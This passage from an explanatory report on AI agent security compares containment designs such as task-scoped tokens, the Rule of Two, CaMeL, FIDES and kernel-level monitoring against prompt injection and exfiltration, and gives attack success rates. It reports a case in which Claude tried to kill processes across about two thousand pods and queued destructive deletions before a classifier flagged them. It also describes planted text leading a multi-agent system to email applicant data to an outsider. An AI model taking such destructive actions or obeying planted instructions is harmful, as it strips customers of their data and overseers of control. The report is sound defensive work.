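The cost of storing full logs is a weaker objection. If each of a million daily calls produced 20 kilobytes of text, a year of logs would come to about 7.3 terabytes. Storing that much at two cents per gigabyte a month would cost about $146 a month, far less than the salary of one person reading the alerts. Extra checking is more expensive, since running AgentSentry on every job would more than double the amount of text the company pays a model to process.

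A firm can reduce that overhead by checking only the jobs in which the assistant could do serious harm. A session needs a replay if it has opened customer records and is about to write to a new address, but hardly needs one if it reads the handbook and has no way to send data out. The extra 20 seconds or so would rarely matter to the person waiting for the email.

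## Containment: limiting what a compromised agent can take

Even a good detector misses some thefts. Containment means limiting the loss by restricting what an agent can reach, on the assumption that an attacker will sometimes gain control of it without anyone noticing. It doesn't make attacks less frequent or less likely to succeed.

At step 5 the office assistant had ten paths out, because data from each of its five sources could leave by mail or by web request. A containment measure can close a path, or leave it open and reduce what could go through it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, uses the term "blast radius" for the harm that remains possible once such controls are working. It points out that even if an agent needs approval to send a message, it may already have read sensitive records and could disclose them some other way.

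### Access that shrinks again

Least privilege is hard to maintain because the access an agent needs changes from task to task throughout the day. OpenAI's answer is to tie access to the task. When someone gives an agent a job, a central system issues a token that records who asked and for what purpose. The agent's software exchanges this token for narrower credentials, each limited to a particular resource and action, which expire when the job ends. If the job needs more access, the agent has to pause until a person approves it or a policy allows it.

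Suppose a customer emails the firm about a late parcel. The assistant needs that email, that customer's record, the courier's website and permission to reply to that customer. Limiting it to these leaves two sources and two outlets, so there are four paths instead of ten. More importantly, a thief could get only one customer record instead of 20,000. However, the system issuing the credentials has to identify the customer without relying on the model, which may already have read a hostile email. It could use the sender's address if the mail system has verified it.

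Short expiry helps mainly against stolen tokens. If the assistant needs the customer records for 20 five-minute jobs a day, its access is live for 100 minutes, or 7% of the day. A token copied during one job would be useless by the evening. Short expiry helps less against planted instructions, which take effect while the assistant is working and its permissions are active. Many services also pair a short-lived token with a longer-lived one used to request replacements, and a thief who copies the longer-lived token can keep getting new short-lived ones.

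Some permissions will have no expiry date, so somebody has to review them on a schedule. One reason to start with the outlets is that removing an unused one from the office assistant closes five paths, while removing an unused source closes two.

The reviewer also needs to check every route to the same data. When Michael and Roesner tried ChatGPT in mid-2026, its chat mode asked for approval of every action covered by a permission setting. Its agent mode, which works through a remote browser, had no such settings and opened Gmail freely. A firm that restricted only the chat mode would have left its mail open to the agent mode.

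### What might have changed the Salesloft and Vercel thefts

The published accounts of both thefts are detailed enough for a rough judgement of which measures would have helped:

| Measure | Salesloft Drift | Vercel |
|---|---|---|
| Administrators approve consent screens | Little effect, since companies had chosen to connect Drift | Could have blocked the "Allow All" grant |
| Narrower permissions | Less data lost, if Drift could work without reading every support case | The employee's account would have been harder to take over |
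| Short-lived tokens | Little effect while the intruder could copy new ones from Drift's systems | Useful once Context.ai had shut the intruder out |
| Scheduled review | Little effect at companies that were using Drift | Could have removed the grant if the employee no longer needed it |
| Tokens that work only from the agent's known addresses | Would have blocked the exports | Would have blocked use from outside Context.ai's systems |

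The best single measure was probably the address restriction for Drift's customers, and administrator control for Vercel. An employee can't grant an outside product access to everything if the company's settings require an administrator's approval. Administrators can tire of requests too, but they see far fewer than a person working with an agent all day.

Both intruders also benefited from secrets that people had stored carelessly. More careful storage would have made the same thefts less valuable and, like the other measures, does not involve the AI model.

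### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's lethal trifecta into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse planted instructions, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate externally

The last property is broader than Willison's version because it covers deleting a file as well as sending one. If a job needs all three properties at once, the agent should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions.

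The office assistant has had all three since step 3. The firm could split the assistant's work into two kinds of session. In a mail session, the assistant would read all five sources and save drafts for the employee to send, but it would have no way to send data out itself. In a web session, it would look up deliveries and could read only the handbook from among the five sources. This would reduce the ten paths to one, which could expose only the handbook. The employee would have to send her own mail and copy tracking numbers from one session to the other.

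This division fails if the sessions share a memory. A note about a customer, saved during a mail session, would be available in a web session that can send data out. Meta allows some movement between configurations. For example, an agent can browse the web and then open internal systems, provided that its external communication is turned off before it opens them and stays off.

The supervision exception is the weakest part of the rule, because testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Meta acknowledges that a user might blindly confirm a warning. It also expects that some popular uses, such as agents that work in the background, will be hard to fit into the rule.

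### CaMeL: planning before reading

Other designs let an agent keep all three properties but prevent outside text from choosing its actions. In June 2025, 11 researchers from organisations including IBM, Google and Microsoft described several designs of this general kind. They say the designs constrain agents "to explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*).

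The best-known example is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025. It develops an idea that Willison had proposed two years earlier, in which a privileged model can use tools but never sees outside text, while a quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who asks an agent to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

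1. The privileged model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the last email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs the program line by line, fetches the email and stores it under a name. The privileged model can refer to the name but doesn't see the text.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns Bob's address. The program requires the answer to have the form of an email address.
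4. The interpreter records that the address came from the email, so it counts as untrusted.
5. Before the message goes out, the interpreter checks the address against the user's rules. It sends the reminder if the address is one the user trusts, and otherwise can ask the user.

Instructions hidden in the email can't add a step, because the privileged model wrote the program before either model had read the email. They could still lead the quarantined model to return the wrong address, which was the flaw in Willison's original proposal. CaMeL deals with this by tracking where each value came from and checking it before use.

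CaMeL would let the office assistant keep its ten paths but attach a condition to each. For instance, the assistant could send a customer's record by mail only to a recipient who had a right to read it.

CaMeL makes the assistant less flexible. The employee often asks it to deal with her morning mail, and the work involved depends on what the messages say. A CaMeL program can contain branches, such as sending an invoice if a customer asks for one, but the privileged model has to write them in advance. Someone also has to write the rules and keep them up to date. CaMeL's designers concede this, worry that users will tire of approval requests, and say that prompt injection is not fully solved.

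They also say that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo, the benchmark from the AgentSentry tests. Later tests show more clearly how CaMeL affects task completion. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports results for five models on 112 professional tasks that a coordinating agent divides among four specialists. Adding CaMeL to every agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Stronger models seem to write better programs in advance, so the drop may continue to shrink as models improve.

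Peters-Gill and colleagues also found a gap in CaMeL's protection when agents work together. In their demonstration, a user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, and the applicant database contained planted text. The coordinating agent put the summary into its message to a notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole message, including the planted text, as a trusted request from its user, so it also emailed the data to an outsider. This happened even though each agent had followed CaMeL's design correctly.

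Their remedy gives agents one channel for instructions and another for data that the receiving agent's planner can't see. They tested it on AgentDojo tasks adapted for several agents, with 949 attacks on each of the five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and none with separate channels. The extra channel lowered completion of the professional tasks by another 3.2 points. These tests used no rules about where data could go, so they show only that planted text couldn't add new actions.

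### Labels that follow the data

CaMeL is one form of information-flow control, which means enforcing rules on where data may go based on where it came from. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present a system from Microsoft called FIDES that gives every piece of data two labels. One records whether the source is trusted, and the other records who may read the data. If an agent produces something from two inputs, *x* and *y*, the result gets the stricter label of each kind. For readers, this means:

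readers of the result = (readers of *x*) ∩ (readers of *y*)

Suppose the employee, a colleague and a customer are all allowed to read the firm's price list, but only the employee and the colleague are allowed to read another customer's contract. If the office assistant writes a reply that draws on both, only the employee and the colleague may read it. The software won't send it to the customer, even if the model has reworded the contract so thoroughly that a filter would miss it.

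Strict labels also cause much of the lost usefulness. After an agent reads one stranger's email, everything it does counts as untrusted, whether or not the email influenced it. FIDES reduces the problem by storing untrusted text under a name, as CaMeL does. The FIDES planner may open the text when a task requires it, but the agent can then do less for the rest of the job.

FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo when it had suitable rules. Some attacks still worked without them, so the protection depends on somebody writing the rules. Costa and colleagues also report that FIDES, using OpenAI's o1 model, completed 16% more tasks than a basic planner when both had to obey the rules.

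Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, put the loss from systems like CaMeL and FIDES at up to 30% of task completion on AgentDojo. They consider this comparison with an unprotected agent unfair because that agent can take risky actions freely, while many real products would ask a person first. They prefer to count how many approvals an agent needs. An agent with enforced rules has to ask only about actions that the rules don't permit.

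Prudentia gives the model the rules so that it can take them into account when planning. It can also prompt the user to endorse a whole email, so if an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. On AgentDojo, Prudentia reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES, and it completed up to 9% more tasks when no approvals were available.

Fewer prompts should help, since people read them less carefully as they accumulate. But the researchers counted prompts in tasks without attacks and assumed that a person would approve them. If the office assistant's user endorsed a hostile email, she would be approving every instruction in it, so she would need to make that one decision more carefully than any of the ten it replaced.

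### Limits at the outlet

The firm could instead leave the assistant's planning unchanged and restrict where it can send things. If mail could go only to colleagues and web requests only to the courier, the five mail paths would stay inside the firm and the other five would lead only to the courier. Those five could be narrowed further if ordinary software, rather than the model, composed the request by filling in the courier's form from a tracking number. Little besides the number could then leave.

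Data can still leave through an allowed destination, as it did in EchoLeak. Many people may have access to the same service, and a message to an honest recipient can contain more than it should. A list of allowed destinations should therefore depend on who can read what arrives there, as well as on who owns the address.

ChatGPT's optional Lockdown Mode takes this approach further. According to OpenAI, browsing in this mode uses only stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves the company's network. Some features are off entirely because OpenAI can't guarantee they are safe. Willison (2026) approves because the restrictions don't depend on the judgment of an AI system, which could be fooled. He considers outlets the easiest part of the trifecta to restrict without making an agent much less useful.

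He also infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined thief. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, replied that the mode is for people at higher risk and involves trade-offs. The office assistant would notice the difference at step 5, since a stored web page can't show where a parcel is today.

OpenAI also has a milder safeguard for ordinary browsing, which aims to stop an agent from leaking a user's data through the web address it requests. OpenAI treats this as one layer among several and says it doesn't make the page itself trustworthy.

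A sandbox is an environment that restricts a program to certain files and network connections. It suits a coding agent that runs commands on someone's laptop. It would be less useful for the office assistant, whose mail and customer records are stored on other companies' servers, because the assistant's tokens work just as well inside one. OpenAI also warns in its guide that the software coordinating an agent doesn't necessarily provide a sandbox, so buyers should check.

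Claude Code's auto mode has a rule against exfiltration that users cannot override. Anthropic calls this kind of rule a hard deny, and organisations can add their own. Hard denies stop a tired user from overruling a correct warning, but a classifier must first recognise that an action is exfiltration, and it missed 7% of Apollo Research's artificial attacks. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

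### Enforcement in the operating system

An agent that runs commands on a computer can't open a file or a network connection without a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, built a system called Argus that checks these requests. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature for running small monitoring programs inside the kernel, so a firm can add it without changing the agent. Argus works as follows:

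1. It records the user's request. It accepts only text that arrived through a channel such as the user's keyboard, so planted text can't pass as a request.
2. It lists the files and addresses that the request names and what the agent may do with each. An administrator can add routine destinations, such as a public code library.
3. It lets most reading go ahead. It pauses an action that could affect something outside the task, such as sending data or deleting an older file, until it has checked the action against the list.
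4. If the list doesn't settle the matter, a separate language model judges whether the action fits the request. It must be at least 70% confident to allow it.
5. If the action fails the check, Argus stops only the process that attempted it. The agent sees an error and can try something else, but by default Argus ends the session once it has used up ten such interventions.

Argus also marks any process that opens a sensitive file, such as a list of passwords, and the mark spreads to whatever that process writes. A marked process can't send data to a routine destination without a further check by the language model. This partly addresses the problem of allowed destinations.

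The researchers tested 126 attack scenarios, running each five times and counting an attack as successful if it worked even once:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without Argus | With Argus | False alarms in harmless runs | Tasks completed, without and with Argus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 0% | 98.4%, 98.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% | 100%, 98.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0% | 0% | 96.8%, 96.8% |
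| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% | 98.4%, 97.6% |

Argus barely reduces the number of tasks an agent completes, but it lets many attacks through. With GPT-5.1 in the same scenarios, 45.2% of attacks succeeded against CaMeL, slightly more than against Argus, and CaMeL completed 77.0% of tasks, far fewer than Argus. Kashyap and colleagues tested their own system on their own benchmark. CaMeL trusts the user's request by design, and 15 of the scenarios put the hostile instruction there, but those scenarios can explain only part of CaMeL's failures.

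Argus did best when an attack ran an unusual command or took a password, and worst when the attack resembled normal work, such as reading a file or fetching a web page. Quiet exfiltration usually resembles normal work. In the three groups of scenarios with such attacks, only 20% to 46.7% of attacks failed against every model except Opus 4.7, which refuses most attacks unaided.

Argus's guarantees do not cover attacks that use only authorised actions, so Argus would add little to the office assistant's protection. At the kernel level, an email to a customer and an email to a stranger both look like a connection to the firm's mail service.

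### After someone finds the compromise

Suppose the firm learns that its assistant has followed instructions in a hostile email. Stopping the assistant and revoking its access are separate jobs, as OpenAI stresses. A token that the assistant has already passed to another service can outlive the assistant's session, while revoking a token doesn't halt work already in progress. A sensible order would be:

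1. Stop the assistant, revoke its tokens and check that the old ones no longer work.
2. Copy its logs and stored notes, which are evidence.
3. Clear the notes, or restore a version from before the email arrived.
4. Replace every password and key that the assistant could have read, as Cloudflare did with its 104 exposed tokens.
5. Work out which data the assistant read and where it sent it, and warn the people affected.

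Clearing the notes is hard because the email that someone noticed may not have been the first. The cautious choice is to delete everything saved since the earliest plausible date of compromise. The employee would then have to teach the assistant her preferences again, which is a minor inconvenience.

The last step depends on the logs. If they show which records the assistant opened, the firm might have to warn a dozen customers. Without such logs, it has to assume the thief took everything within reach, which means warning 20,000. Tying access to single tasks would also lower that number, even with no logs at all. If the assistant handled 20 customer jobs a day and the compromise lasted 11 days, the dwell time for Drift's customers, it could have opened at most 220 customer records.

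None of these steps recovers the stolen data, but a good response prevents a second theft and makes stolen passwords useless. OpenAI advises firms to rehearse their response, including to an attempted transfer of sensitive data, before giving agents broad autonomy. It also recommends letting software respond automatically only in narrow ways that people have approved beforehand. That seems wise, since most alerts are false, and shutting down every agent at each one would cause more disruption than the thefts.

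### Fixed limits or more resistant models

Security specialists disagree about how much containment is necessary. Some want fixed limits that hold whatever the model does, because any model can be fooled. Others rely mainly on models that resist attacks, with several layers of checks around them.

Willison argues for fixed limits because "99% is a failing grade" in security, where attackers will look for the other 1%. OpenAI, which builds the models, accepts part of this argument. In December 2025 it wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams, as Fortune (2025) reports. The company's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) adds that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people. A filter that looks for odd phrases will miss a message that merely sounds reasonable.

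Government guidance also leans towards fixed limits. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects some risk to remain however well developers train their models. The guide from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advises keeping agents away from sensitive data for now. In the United States, the standards institute NIST and its AI centre, CAISI, have started an AI Agent Standards Initiative. OpenAI's guide lists both this initiative and NIST's guidance on "zero trust" among the efforts to adapt older security rules to agents. Under zero trust, a request doesn't get access just because it comes from inside the network.

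The best evidence for relying on models is that attacks on the newest ones rarely succeed. With every check switched off, 0.09% of Trajectory Labs' attacks worked on Anthropic's latest models. In the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, none of the 949 attacks worked on an unprotected GPT-5.5, and 1.5% worked on Claude Fable 5. CaMeL therefore had almost no successful attacks to prevent, yet it lowered these two models' scores on the professional tasks by 13.4 points. If the office assistant handled 50 jobs a day, that drop would mean nearly seven more failures daily.

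But those attacks came from a fixed set. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a larger test in which attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every leading model. Models that resist attacks can also refuse harmless tasks. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 in the benchmark, perhaps because it associated them with attacks.

Layered checks can also catch actions that nobody thought to write a rule against. In one of Anthropic's internal cases, Claude tried to shut down processes across about two thousand pods (groups of programs running together) and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. A company might never have written a rule for that situation, but the classifier flagged the commands before they ran.

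*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) evaluated ten published defences and found that most were either insecure or made the agent considerably less useful.

The two camps differ less in practice than in their arguments. OpenAI trains its models to resist attacks and also offers Lockdown Mode. In its guide, OpenAI says that an advisory check, such as a model reviewing another model's actions, should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically. Anthropic has hard denies, and Argus uses a language model when its fixed rules don't cover a case. The camps still disagree mainly about how much an agent should be able to do by default.

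The choice between relying on a model's resistance to attack and imposing a fixed limit should depend on whether the damage can be undone. If a resistant model occasionally moves the wrong meeting, somebody can move it back, and a fixed limit would cause more trouble than it prevented. The theft of customer records can't be undone, and an attacker can keep sending emails until one works. A fixed limit that keeps the records away from every channel that leads outside remains equally effective however many times the attacker tries.

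The firm could use a design like CaMeL only for jobs that involve customer records and rely on the model's resistance for the rest. If those make up 10 of the assistant's 50 daily jobs, the same 13.4-point drop in the share of jobs completed would mean losing between one and two jobs a day instead of seven.
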